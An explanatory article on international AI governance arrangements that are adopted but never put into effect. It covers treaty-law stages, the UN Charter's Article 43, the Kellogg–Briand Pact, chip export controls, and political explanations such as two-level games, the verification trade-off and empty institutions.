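# International AI governance arrangements that are declared but never put into effect

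## What counts as declared but never put into effect

International AI governance arrangements are the treaties, declarations, trade rules and joint bodies through which governments try to limit or steer artificial intelligence (AI) across borders. Some of them amount to a control regime, which is a set of rules limiting who may build, hold or trade a technology, together with any bodies that run those rules. Such regimes have covered nuclear materials and chemical weapons for decades, and advanced computer chips more recently. Governments sometimes announce a limit, or approve a treaty text at a conference, and then never apply it, though officials may continue to cite the document for years.

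States were declaring arrangements and never putting them into effect long before AI. Much has to happen between a declaration and a working control, and where the process stops determines what, if anything, the states still owe one another.

### From announcement to enforcement

The process usually begins when leaders publicly announce that they have agreed on something, though there may be no text yet. Whether the announcement is legally binding depends on what the states intended, and the document's title is a poor guide to that. States often choose the word "declaration" to avoid legal obligations, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, yet the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong was a treaty. Even a spoken promise from one foreign minister to another can be binding.

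Adoption is the formal approval of a text. It fixes the wording but does not by itself commit any state to the content. The 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980) sets the rules for this stage and the next few. Under Article 9, adoption requires the consent of all the states that drew up the text or, at an international conference, the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting.

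Signature comes next. For routine agreements between two states, it is often the last step, because the parties have agreed that signing will bind them. More important treaties normally also require ratification, which is a state's final consent to be bound. The time between signature and ratification allows a government to win approval at home and pass any laws the treaty needs, but many treaties have signatories that never ratify. The US Senate voted down the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1928 Kellogg-Briand Pact to Outlaw War* recounts.

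A treaty binds the states that have ratified it only once it enters into force. Article 24 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets the negotiators set the conditions for this. If they set none, every negotiating state must consent first. Most treaties with many parties therefore include a threshold, usually a fixed number of ratifications and sometimes a requirement that particular states be among them. If the threshold names particular states, any one of them can keep the treaty from entering into force. Even uncontroversial treaties can wait a long time. The Vienna Convention was adopted in May 1969 and entered into force in January 1980. A companion convention of 1986, on treaties with international organisations, was still not in force in 1999, according to that year's United Nations Treaty Collection guide.

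Implementation covers the acts that make a rule operate, such as passing domestic laws, hiring staff, carrying out inspections, issuing licences and imposing penalties. Once a treaty is in force, this work is mostly administrative. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, parties must perform the treaty in good faith (Article 26) and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for failing to do so (Article 27), but the Convention does not provide a budget or inspectors. A treaty can therefore remain in force indefinitely while its parties neither fund its implementation nor hire inspectors.

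Parties use verification to check on one another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that successful verification for AI would require governments to account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that they were being used harmlessly. This stage fails if a state refuses to admit inspectors, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects military data centres to be a particular obstacle.

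Enforcement, the response to a violation, comes last. The general remedy in treaty law is Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which allows the other parties, under certain conditions, to suspend or end a treaty when one party commits a material breach. This remedy is poorly suited to a limit on a dangerous technology because using it suspends or ends the limit.

### What states owe before a treaty is in force

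Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose" until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. A state that has ratified has the same obligation until the treaty enters into force, provided that entry into force "is not unduly delayed". The article does not specify how many years would count as undue delay.

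Article 18 imposes only a narrow duty on signatories. Suppose a group of states signed a treaty capping the size of AI data centres. A signatory would not yet have to shrink its existing data centres or let anyone count the chips inside them. Rushing to build a giant one before the cap took effect might well violate Article 18, though lawyers could dispute this, and the signatory could end its duty by announcing that it would not ratify the treaty.

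Two other provisions allow some or all of a treaty to apply before it enters into force. Under Article 24, the procedural clauses, such as those on how states consent and when the treaty takes effect, apply from adoption, because the treaty could never enter into force without them. Article 25 lets the negotiating states agree to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally before it is in force. Unless they agree otherwise, a state can stop by giving notice that it will not become a party. Legal status alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a control is operating, since a control can operate before it is in force and can also be in force without being carried out.

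### A definition, and four forms

A control counts as declared but never put into effect if governments have publicly adopted it, or announced it as settled, but nobody applies its central obligations, meaning those that carry out its purpose. Other activity, such as a secretariat or an annual meeting, doesn't count as putting the control into effect, because almost every abandoned regime leaves some behind.

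Such controls take four forms.

| Form | Legal position | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in force | States have adopted the text, and many may have ratified it, but it has not met its threshold | Binding force | The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty |
| In force but not implemented | The rule binds | The laws, staff or further agreements it needs in order to work | Article 43 of the UN Charter |
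| Suspended | The text stands, but its application is on hold, often until a set date | Present effect | A treaty that all its parties agree to pause |
| In effect but not enforced | The rule binds | The will of officials to apply it | The US AI Diffusion Rule of 2025 |

These cases differ in who could put the control into effect. A treaty that never entered into force needs the missing ratifications, which may depend on a hostile legislature in a single country. An unimplemented treaty needs someone to carry it out. A suspension with an expiry date can end without a new agreement. The Vienna Convention allows suspension under the treaty's own terms or by consent of all the parties (Article 57), and in some circumstances between only some of them (Article 58). Non-enforcement can begin and end with an instruction to staff. The US Commerce Department set aside the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide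 licensing scheme for AI chips, in this way, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

Several neighbouring cases fall outside the definition. One is a proposal that no government or conference adopted. Nobody could rely on it, because nobody had claimed that the matter was settled. Another is a treaty that worked for a time and was then broken, since its parties had set up the means of carrying it out and learned something about each other's conduct. A third is a treaty that states carry out in full because its terms require almost nothing. It may be useless, but its parties do apply it. *Intergovernmental Institutions*, a review of research on environmental agreements by Mitchell, Underdal and colleagues, distinguishes compliance, meaning that behaviour matches the rules, from effectiveness, meaning that the rules changed the behaviour.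 A treaty can have high compliance and very little effect.

### Article 43 of the UN Charter

The founders of the United Nations wanted the Security Council to have a military force to back its decisions, which the League of Nations had lacked. In Article 43 of the UN Charter, all members undertook to make armed forces available to the Council "on its call and in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". The Council was to begin negotiating those agreements "as soon as possible", but eighty years later there are still none.

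*Article 43*, from the United Nations' own record of Charter practice, describes the one serious attempt to put that article into effect. In February 1946 the Security Council asked its Military Staff Committee, made up of the military chiefs of the five permanent members, to study the question. The committee's report of April 1947 showed agreement on 25 of 41 proposed articles and a split over what each permanent member should contribute. The Soviet Union wanted contributions equal in size and composition. China, France, Britain and the United States wanted "comparable" ones, so that one country might send mainly ships and another mainly infantry. In June and July 1947 the Council provisionally approved the agreed articles, failed to settle the dispute over contributions, and adjourned. Fourteen years later Edward Heath, then a British minister, told Parliament that there had been no progress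 since 1946–48 (Hansard, 1961).

*A Primer on Articles 43–47 of the U.N. Charter* (Levin, 2024) traces the later history. The item stayed on the Council's list of open business until 1997. Russia and the UN Secretary-General showed interest in reviving the system in the 1990s, but Britain and the United States did not publicly support the idea. In place of that system, the Council has authorised volunteer coalitions to fight in Korea, Kuwait and Libya, and it staffs peacekeeping missions with troops that members offer case by case. The Military Staff Committee still exists and met 33 times in 2023.

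Article 43 of the UN Charter belongs among controls that are in force but not implemented. Its central obligation was for states to commit forces in advance and keep them available on call, and no state has ever committed any in this way. A later United Nations volume treats the neighbouring articles, including those on the Military Staff Committee, as presupposing the agreements that would have committed these forces. There are reasonable doubts about this classification, since the Charter is in force, the committee meets, and the Security Council obtains troops by other means, but none of this fulfils the central obligation.

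Levin provisionally concludes that Article 43 of the UN Charter is still binding. The members have never agreed to end it, and long disuse does not cancel a treaty provision unless the states' conduct shows that they meant to drop it. Arguably, no state has broken it either, because the duty to open negotiations falls on the Council, which is a UN organ and not a party to the Charter. Levin notes the counterargument that the states on the Council are parties and have blocked it from acting. An obligation can thus be binding and unperformed for eight decades without a clear violator, which was possible here because the drafters adopted the obligation and left its terms to be settled later.

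### The Kellogg–Briand Pact

The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 is a harder case, because it left nothing to negotiate. Its parties agreed to renounce war "as an instrument of national policy" and to settle their disputes peacefully. Fifteen states signed it in Paris that August, and dozens more joined. It took effect on 24 July 1929 (The Nation, *July 24, 1929*).

The negotiators of the Kellogg-Briand Pact expected little from it. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the French foreign minister, Aristide Briand, proposed a two-country pact in 1927 to keep the United States from interfering in a future war between France and Germany. Frank Kellogg, the US secretary of state, disliked the idea but could not easily refuse a popular offer of peace. He stalled, then proposed opening the pact to every country, which weakened any special commitment to France. The parties created no body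 to judge violations and prescribed no response to them. According to the US State Department's *The Kellogg-Briand Pact* (2021), the terms were loose enough for signatories to keep claiming a right of self-defence. The Pact did nothing to prevent Japan's invasion of Manchuria in 1931.

The Pact is better classed as a treaty that was in operation and was violated than as one "in effect but not enforced". The latter requires an authority that could enforce a rule and chooses not to, and the Pact created none. This puts the Pact just outside the definition. A ban on starting wars needs very little implementation, since a state complies by not starting one. Most of the signatories complied for some years, though many would presumably have done the same without a treaty. Japan then broke a rule that bound it. The Pact's later history supports this classification. After the Second World War, tribunals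 at Nuremberg and Tokyo convicted German and Japanese leaders of waging aggressive war, and the US State Department treats those verdicts as an early sign that the norm had taken hold.

The classification is debatable, and the same question will come up with AI. A pledge never to use AI for some purpose, with no inspectors or penalties, resembles the Pact, while a promise to set up data centre inspections later resembles Article 43.

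### Compute, chips and export controls

Most serious proposals to control AI begin with hardware. Developers train an AI model by running data through algorithms on a very large number of processors. The processing power used to train and run models is called compute, and it comes mostly from specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people.

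Their reasons are mostly physical. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which makes it hard to hide. A government can keep chips from a buyer, whereas an algorithm spreads as soon as someone publishes it. Officials can also count chips and measure their performance, which lets them set numerical thresholds. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations. Very few firms make the hardware. Between 2020 and 2023, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for the most advanced chips, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced production. Those shares will have changed, but Barnett still found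 the supply chain extremely concentrated in August 2026, with most AI computing power in relatively few large data centres.

A finished model is much harder to contain because it is a file, about a terabyte for the largest openly available models. Barnett points out that a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 processors to train can run on a handful. No government could easily prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. The case for controlling chips rests largely on acting before a model has been trained.

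The main tool so far is the export control, a national rule requiring a licence to send listed goods, software or technology abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list of controlled items and a separate list of restricted foreign organisations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates export controls on chips as the most fully operational way of enforcing limits on AI hardware. Part of the reason is surely that one government can issue an export control by itself, without collecting signatures or meeting a ratification threshold. The ways it can fail are therefore suspension, non-enforcement and weak policing.

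Until recently, the controls dealt mainly with shipments, and a Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on one in another country. A November 2026 rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addresses this remote access. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company based in China or certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. Chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if their owner later uses them this way. The agency's authority to do this is less settled. BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity as a service, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes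 that the agency had backed a bill in Congress to obtain the power it now appears to claim.

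## Why governments adopt arrangements they do not carry out

How an arrangement stalls legally is a poor guide to why it stalls. A treaty can miss its ratification threshold because one legislature voted it down or because the negotiators never wanted it to work, and a remedy for the first problem would be useless for the second.

Governments carry out most of their agreements, at least in the environmental field, where they have made about 1,300 multilateral ones. The political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov said in an interview for the Ecopolitics Podcast's *Multilateral Agreements and Institutions in Global Ecopolitics* (2021) that most states comply with most of these agreements, although very few carry any penalty. Many of them presumably require little. Still, governments do not seem to routinely sign agreements and forget them, so the failures need specific explanations. This section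 discusses five reasons, which often occur together.

### Rejection at home

*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international negotiation as a game played at two tables at once. Negotiators from different countries work out a text at the first table (Level I), and each of them faces the people at home whose consent the deal needs at the second (Level II). Putnam used "ratification" more broadly than treaty lawyers do, to cover any domestic decision needed to endorse a deal or carry it out. A debtor country's unions can therefore defeat an agreement with the International Monetary Fund by refusing to cooperate with the spending cuts. Ratification in this sense is not limited to democracies, and in 1930 the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty.

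Putnam's central concept is the win-set, all the international (Level I) agreements that would gain enough support at home in a yes-or-no vote. Legislators cannot amend the text without reopening the talks, so they compare it only with having no agreement. A deal can last only if the two sides' win-sets overlap. A win-set shrinks if the voters or legislators concerned would lose little from having no deal, so Putnam expected large, self-sufficient countries such as the United States to make fewer agreements.

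Suppose countries A and B are negotiating a cap on AI data centres and have only to settle the number of foreign inspections each year. B's parliament distrusts A and will accept no fewer than 10. A's senate has 100 members, most of whom dislike foreign inspections. Of the 100, 67 would accept 12 inspections, 60 would accept 14, and 51 would accept 16. A's constitution requires a two-thirds majority, so only 10, 11 or 12 inspections will pass in both countries. If it required a simple majority, any number from 10 to 16 would pass.

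The negotiators settle on 14. A's senate then votes 60 to 40 in favour, but the treaty fails because it needs 67 votes.

A's negotiator would not have signed if the count had been certain. As Putnam points out, failed ratifications happen only because negotiators are unsure what will pass. A's president may have hoped to win over seven senators through loyalty or favours, much as Jimmy Carter's White House offered public works projects to wavering senators during the fight over the Panama Canal Treaty. B's negotiators may have taken A's warning that 12 was the limit for a bluff. They had some reason to, because negotiators who seem to have little room to compromise at home get better terms, so every negotiator is tempted to complain about a difficult legislature. If B's minimum had been 13, no text could have passed in both countries, and the talks would have either broken down or produced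 a treaty that was bound to fail.

Trade talks provide examples of governments failing to deliver what their negotiators or leaders had agreed to. During the Kennedy Round of the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a way of valuing certain imports for tariffs, but Congress did not approve the change. Prime Minister Sato of Japan could not deliver a promise on textiles that he had made to President Nixon. President Carter complained in his memoirs that many treaties never come up for consideration because 34 senators can block any treaty.

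Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a government meant to keep its promise but could not. In voluntary defection, which is more familiar, a government could keep its promise but decides not to. The two can be hard to tell apart from outside, since a government that has changed its mind can blame its legislature.

Domestic disagreement does not always stop governments from keeping international promises. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of its national product, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7% growth, and Carter promised to free domestic oil prices by the end of 1980. The leaders signed no treaty and did not set the order in which they would act. The Germans and Japanese acted more than six months before Carter did, so he could have accepted their concessions without keeping his own promise. Yet the three governments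 carried out virtually everything they had pledged. Putnam attributes this to a faction within each government that already wanted the policy its foreign partners were demanding, but was losing the argument until the summit. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. This is a single, favourable case, but it suggests that governments are more likely to keep an international promise if somebody powerful at home already wanted the policy.

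### A change of government

The longer the gap between adopting a rule and applying it, the more likely it is that a different government will be in office by then. The new government can easily drop a control that has not yet started, because there are no inspectors to dismiss, firms have spent little on complying, and the other parties have usually not given up anything in return. An outgoing government may prefer a late starting date, since it gets credit for the announcement and leaves the burden of applying the rule to its successor. One US administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, and the next set it aside.

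Treaties that need ratification by particular states are especially vulnerable to changes of government. For example, if a treaty cannot enter into force until five named countries ratify it, and each independently has a 20% chance of electing a hostile government first, the probability that none of them does is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

A change of government endangers a policy only if the new leaders dislike it. President Carter's domestic advisers got the last stage of oil price decontrol postponed until 1981, after the presidential election that Carter lost to Ronald Reagan. Reagan wanted decontrol and completed it ahead of schedule in January 1981.

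A new government can also revive an arrangement. Under George W. Bush, the United States opposed a legally binding treaty on mercury pollution and favoured voluntary measures. Kalfagianni and Young (2022), in *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA*, a review of 147 journal articles, list American leadership after a change in domestic politics among the factors that started negotiations on a binding convention. Earlier research by the UN's environment programme had helped by leading many states to rethink their interests. A stalled control may therefore be worth keeping formally in place, although its supporters cannot know how long they will have to wait.

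### Verification left for later

Negotiators often settle what they can and refer the rest to a committee. When the subject is a dangerous technology, they tend to leave verification for the committee. A government can easily endorse a principle because each party can interpret the words in its own way. To agree on a verification scheme, it must decide which sites outsiders may enter, how much notice they must give, and who sees what they find. Armed forces and companies that took no interest in the principle then start to object. By then the leaders have already announced the agreement and public pressure on them has probably eased, so they have less reason to compromise on the hardest part of the negotiation.

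Article 43 of the UN Charter failed in roughly this way, although the unsettled question was the size of each state's military contribution. In the atomic energy talks of 1945 to 1948, both superpowers supported international control but never agreed on the terms of inspection and enforcement.

The same two governments later handled the problem differently. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 eliminated all their land-based missiles of that range. Coe and Vaynman recount in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that the two sides settled which missiles to ban before they agreed on inspections, and that the dispute over inspections held up the treaty until the very last stages. The governments accepted this delay. If they had first signed a declaration of principle and left inspections to a working group, they might have ended up with only the declaration.

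Postponing a decision can do little harm if the decision is how strict a limit should be. The Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances has procedures for speeding up its deadlines and adding new families of chemicals, and Kalfagianni and Young discuss it as an example of a regime that tackles a problem step by step. The ozone treaties also had an easier subject because, as Dimitrov explained on the Ecopolitics Podcast, the harmful chemicals came from a few identifiable industries that other countries could monitor without much trouble. The parties could start with modest limits because each could see roughly what the others were doing. When states cannot see this, none can safely do its part until they agree on how to verify compliance.

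### Inspections that reveal too much

Sometimes the parties cannot agree on inspections because no scheme would suit them both. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman use this to explain why arms control in general is rare. An arms race is expensive and often leaves both sides about where they began, so both would gain from agreeing to the same outcome without the expense. Coe and Vaynman find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting the other side look. They argue that the difficulty is what else inspectors would see. A visit to confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also show how to attack the base.

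In their model, state A monitors and state B might secretly arm. If A relies only on spies, satellites and the like, B will keep to a deal when

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ(W − V)

S is the surplus that the deal creates because neither side has to arm or fight. τ is the chance that A detects an attempt to arm, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds within one period. k is B's cost of arming, W is what B could get in a conflict once armed, and V is what B gets if the deal collapses. δ is a number below 1 that discounts future gains. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, weighted by the chance that the cheating comes to light, either because A detects it or because B succeeds and everyone sees the new weapons. The right side is B's expected gain from cheating, minus the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of detection that satisfies this condition the transparency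 requirement.

When A's own intelligence meets the requirement, the two sides can make a "closed deal" with no inspections. Otherwise, B has to allow inspections, and the deal must also meet a security requirement: what A learns must not make A prefer attacking B, or building up its own forces, to keeping the deal. If inspections revealed only whether B was complying, some deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because B could allow more inspection until cheating was no longer worthwhile. But inspections usually reveal more than that, so the two requirements can conflict, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

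A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deal can become impossible. B has ten military sites where it could hide banned work. Keeping the deal is worth 10 points to B. Cheating is worth 30 if A misses it and nothing if A catches it, so B will comply only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. If B hides one project, A must therefore inspect seven of the sites. Keeping the deal is also worth 10 points to A, while turning against B would be worth 4, plus 1 for every site A has inspected. The two options are equal at six sites, but at seven A would do better to use what it has learned against B. B foresees this and refuses the seventh inspection. Small changes in the situation can make the deal possible again.

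| Situation | Sites A must inspect | Sites B can safely open | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original numbers | 7 | 6 | No |
| Each site reveals half as much (0.5 points) | 7 | 10 | Yes |
| Satellites already cover 4 of the 10 sites | 3 | 6 | Yes |
| Successful cheating is worth 20 points to B | 5 | 6 | Yes |

The last row describes a looser limit. Coe and Vaynman argue that a ceiling of a hundred nuclear weapons is easier to police than a total ban, because a few hidden bombs matter far less when the other side is allowed a hundred.

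Their first historical case is Iraq between the 1991 Gulf War and the American invasion of 2003. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the sites of the Special Security Office. Inspectors needed access to that office because it had been in charge of hiding the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

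Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, mostly in the open, and the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear about any new one. The Washington and London naval treaties therefore needed no inspectors, and they restrained the naval arms race until the mid-1930s, when Germany and Japan abandoned them after political changes at home. Aircraft were much harder to limit because a factory could switch from civilian to military models. France would not accept limits without inspections. Britain opposed inspections, partly because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low and it did not want France to find out how weak its promise of protection was.

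The Cold War evidence is the most useful because the outcome changed while the two parties stayed the same. In 1964 the superpowers failed to agree to freeze their nuclear delivery systems. They agreed on a similar idea in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, after satellites made it possible to count missile silos. Satellites could not track the mobile missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) talks. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", which the Soviet Union rejected, and officials in Washington eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections at American factories either. In the second round, the Americans proposed intrusive inspections with access to only one production facility, and a sensor at its exit that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of permitted ones.

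These three settings account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose them for their variety, and the trade-off may not have decided the outcome in all three, even though it appears in each. In the INF case, the Soviet position changed largely because political leaders came to believe that their generals were hiding waste and incompetence, and that inspections would do little harm to Soviet power, so the politics may have changed before the assessment of the risks did. Coe and Vaynman argue that domestic fights over arms control are so difficult only because the trade-off is usually severe. This seems too strong as a general account of why agreements fail at home, since Congress and the Japanese government let down their trading partners with no military secrets at stake. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*,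 accepts that proving compliance without helping spies is a central problem, and turns to the broader question of why adversaries negotiate at all.

The theory also predicts that if the trade-off is severe, governments will make no deal at all, rather than make one and fail to carry it out. They are more likely to make a hollow deal when the public or their allies expect an agreement, because leaders then have a reason to announce the principle and say little about inspections.

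### Institutions meant to do nothing

In the cases so far, somebody wanted the arrangement to work, but Dimitrov argues that sometimes nobody with enough power does. He first made this argument about forests, in *Hostage to Norms* (2005). In his view, governments feel bound to keep cooperating on the environment even after an initiative has failed, because walking away would break a widely shared norm. They therefore create hollow institutions, some of which he calls "decoys" meant to prevent real governance.

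His later study, *Empty Institutions in Global Environmental Politics*, develops the idea. According to the Ecopolitics Podcast, he has taken part in UN environmental negotiations since 1999. He uses "empty institution" to mean a body or agreement whose mandate excludes making or carrying out policy. This category is narrower than weak institutions. A regulator with a tiny budget is weak, but it could do more with more money, whereas an empty institution would have to change its mandate first.

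Dimitrov applies the concept to three cases. Governments set up the UN Forum on Forests in 2000, after years of talks failed to produce a forest treaty. They created the Commission on Sustainable Development to follow up on the promises of the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio. A group of leaders put together the Copenhagen Accord, a short political text, at the end of the 2009 climate conference, and the full conference only "took note" of it.

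Dimitrov finds that empty institutions serve two functions. The first is to hide failure, since a new accord or forum gives leaders something to announce. At the Copenhagen climate summit, 119 heads of state and government had gathered in front of the world's press and could hardly go home with nothing. The second function is to deflect pressure, and an institution can do this for years. Once it exists, Dimitrov told the Ecopolitics Podcast, states can answer calls for action by saying "We don't need anything else". This makes it harder to create an institution that does the work.

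The motives behind a mandate are much harder to establish than its contents. Diplomats may not admit that they set out to create something useless, and those who opposed the result may be too ready to accuse others of it. Delegations also want different things. Some that voted for a powerless forum may have spent years asking for a treaty and accepted the forum as the best they could get. Later use does not prove the original purpose either, since a government can use a body as an excuse for inaction even if it once hoped the body would succeed.

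Dimitrov's account of the climate talks suggests an innocent explanation for some empty texts. The talks run by consensus, so one country can block almost anything. In 2007, he recalled on the Ecopolitics Podcast, Saudi Arabia objected to a map of future water supplies in a report by the UN's climate science panel. The other delegations were furious, but after a day and a half of argument the map came out of the report. If enough countries each remove the part they dislike, the final text may require nothing even though most of the drafters wanted more. Someone watching the talks in person can see who tried to strengthen a text and who cut it down. But Dimitrov was not a detached observer, because he has had a formal role in the European Union's delegation to the talks since 2009, the year of Copenhagen.

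A more hopeful school holds that weak arrangements can grow stronger if states keep meeting and build on what they have. The years after Copenhagen are a good test of this view, because the accord is one of Dimitrov's own examples. In 2010 governments met again in Cancún and adopted agreements that he calls "very substantive", over Bolivia's objections. Kalfagianni and Young report that analysts gave much of the credit to the Mexican presidency, which ran an open process, produced a single negotiating text in good time and won back the delegates' trust. In 2011 the parties set a 2015 deadline for a new agreement, and they met it by adopting a treaty in Paris. The treaty requires every party to submit a national climate plan and provides for regular global stocktakes meant to encourage stronger plans. The Copenhagen Accord had already relied on pledges that each country chose for itself.

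This history counts against part of Dimitrov's reading. If governments wrote the Copenhagen Accord to neutralise pressure for further action, the attempt failed within a year. The Accord could still have helped leaders hide a failure, since they needed to hide it for only a few weeks.

The hopeful view also needs qualifying, because the accord did not grow by itself. Governments reopened the talks under better management and with a deadline. Such reform is rare, and *Change in Global Environmental Politics* (2022) offers a plausible explanation: states will make the large investment it requires only if they expect others to do the same at the same time, and institutions drift until such a moment arrives. The 2015 deadline probably created such a moment. Dimitrov's other two cases had no comparable turning point. Governments replaced the Commission on Sustainable Development with another forum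 in 2013, and the world still has no global forest treaty. This small sample suggests that an empty institution can be a step towards a working one, but it would be unwise to count on it.

The Cairo Review (2023) stretches Dimitrov's term too far by applying it to the whole series of UN climate conferences because nearly thirty years of them have not prevented dangerous warming. An institution can have a real mandate and still fail to solve the problem. The Paris Agreement gives its parties tasks, such as preparing and submitting plans, and they carry out many of them. They do so although the agreement's compliance provisions are, by Dimitrov's account, even weaker than those of the Kyoto Protocol, under which a violator faced only a larger target in the next period. A forum with a mandate only to talk, such as the UN's dialogue on AI, is not necessarily a decoy either, because its founders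 may have intended it as a first stage.

### How to tell the causes apart

Each cause should leave different traces, and most of them are visible without access to secret papers.

| Cause | What to look for | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection at home | The leaders who signed keep campaigning for the text, and the votes fall short | They never submit it, although it would probably pass |
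| Change of government | Work stops soon after a handover to leaders who had opposed the arrangement | Work had already stopped under the old government |
| Verification left for later | The text refers inspections to further talks, which stall on that subject | The parties agreed on inspections and still did nothing |
| Inspections that reveal too much | A state refuses access to a few sensitive sites and grants it elsewhere | It also refuses methods that would protect its secrets |
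| Meant to do nothing | The mandate rules out decisions, and members cite the body when they reject stronger proposals | Members press for a wider mandate or offer money |

Governments' own explanations deserve less weight than these signs. A president who has lost interest in a treaty will prefer to blame the senate, and a government that never wanted inspections can claim to be protecting military secrets. Dates help to check the first explanation, because blaming the senate is unconvincing if the president had a friendly majority there for two years and did not ask for a vote.

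The second problem, telling a cheat from an honest state with secrets, is harder because both will turn inspectors away. American officials got this wrong in Iraq. One way to tell them apart, suggested by the INF talks, is to offer a narrower inspection, such as a sensor that detects only the banned item. An honest state should be interested in the offer, while a cheat has a strong reason to find a new objection. A very suspicious honest state might still refuse if it believed the sensor contained something else.

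It is also hard to tell at first whether governments have merely postponed verification or face an impossible trade-off between checking compliance and protecting military secrets, because in both cases they have agreed on a principle without providing for inspectors. The difference should appear once experts try to design a verification scheme. If they find one that both militaries can tolerate, the governments delayed out of convenience or haste. If every draft is either too weak for one side or too revealing for the other, more meetings will not help until the technology or the terms of the limit change.

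In every case, early preparation is a useful sign that a government intends to carry out an agreement. Such a government usually drafts the necessary laws, requests a budget and sounds out the people who could stop the agreement before it has to. Putnam recounts that Carter sent Senator Robert Byrd to Germany before the Bonn summit. Carter then explained his political problems at home to Chancellor Schmidt in a long private conversation, and persuaded him that freeing oil prices immediately was impossible but that he could manage it by 1981. Carter would have had little reason to do this if he had expected the deal to lapse.

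## How a control that is not yet applied gives bargaining leverage

A government can benefit from a control that nobody has applied. Countries that expect the control to hurt them may make concessions to avoid it, and countries that want it to exist may offer others incentives to join. A government can also benefit from talks about the control even if it wants those talks to fail. A control can therefore go unused for years and still satisfy the people who announced it.

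### Four uses of a prospective control

The most direct way to use an unapplied control is to threaten to apply it unless the other side gives something up. The control is a bargaining chip if its holder would rather trade it away than apply it. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points to trade disputes in which one country, typically the United States, threatened tariffs that would hurt both sides unless its partners opened their markets further.

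A government can also set conditions for joining. This works best if the arrangement cannot go ahead without that government, as with a treaty that takes effect only once particular states have ratified it. West Germany was in a similar position in 1978, when NATO was considering new American nuclear missiles for Western Europe. Burr (2009), in *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision*, a collection of declassified documents, reports that West German officials refused to accept additional land-based systems unless other NATO countries took some too. The final plan met this condition by spreading the missiles over five countries.

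A party can also gain time or information from talks about a control. In *How Nations Negotiate* (1964), Iklé called such gains the side effects of negotiation. In *Words of War* (2025), Min calls negotiations "insincere" when a party pursues them mainly for their side effects. In the early 1970s, several NATO countries wanted to cut their armies, and the United States feared that it would have to fill the gap. It proposed that NATO negotiate joint reductions with the Soviet bloc instead. Min writes that both superpowers encouraged these talks but intended them to languish. The talks collapsed years later, and the NATO countries had largely kept up their military spending. American labour law forbids employers and unions from stalling in this way, but governments have few ways to stop each other from doing it.

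When negotiations cover several issues, each side also learns what the other is willing to fight for, as Trager (2024) argues in *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy*. A government that offers to trade a control away shows that it wants something else more, which may be awkward if it has described the control as vital to its security.

Finally, a government can propose terms that the other side has to refuse, and then blame it for the failure. *The Politics of Disarmament* (1962), by John Spanier and Joseph Nogee, describes this practice in Soviet-American negotiations. A disarmament plan would contain popular proposals along with at least one clause, the "joker", that the rival could not accept. When the rival rejected the plan, the government that proposed it could accuse the rival of opposing disarmament altogether. Historians still argue about whether the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal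 for international control of atomic energy, was an example.

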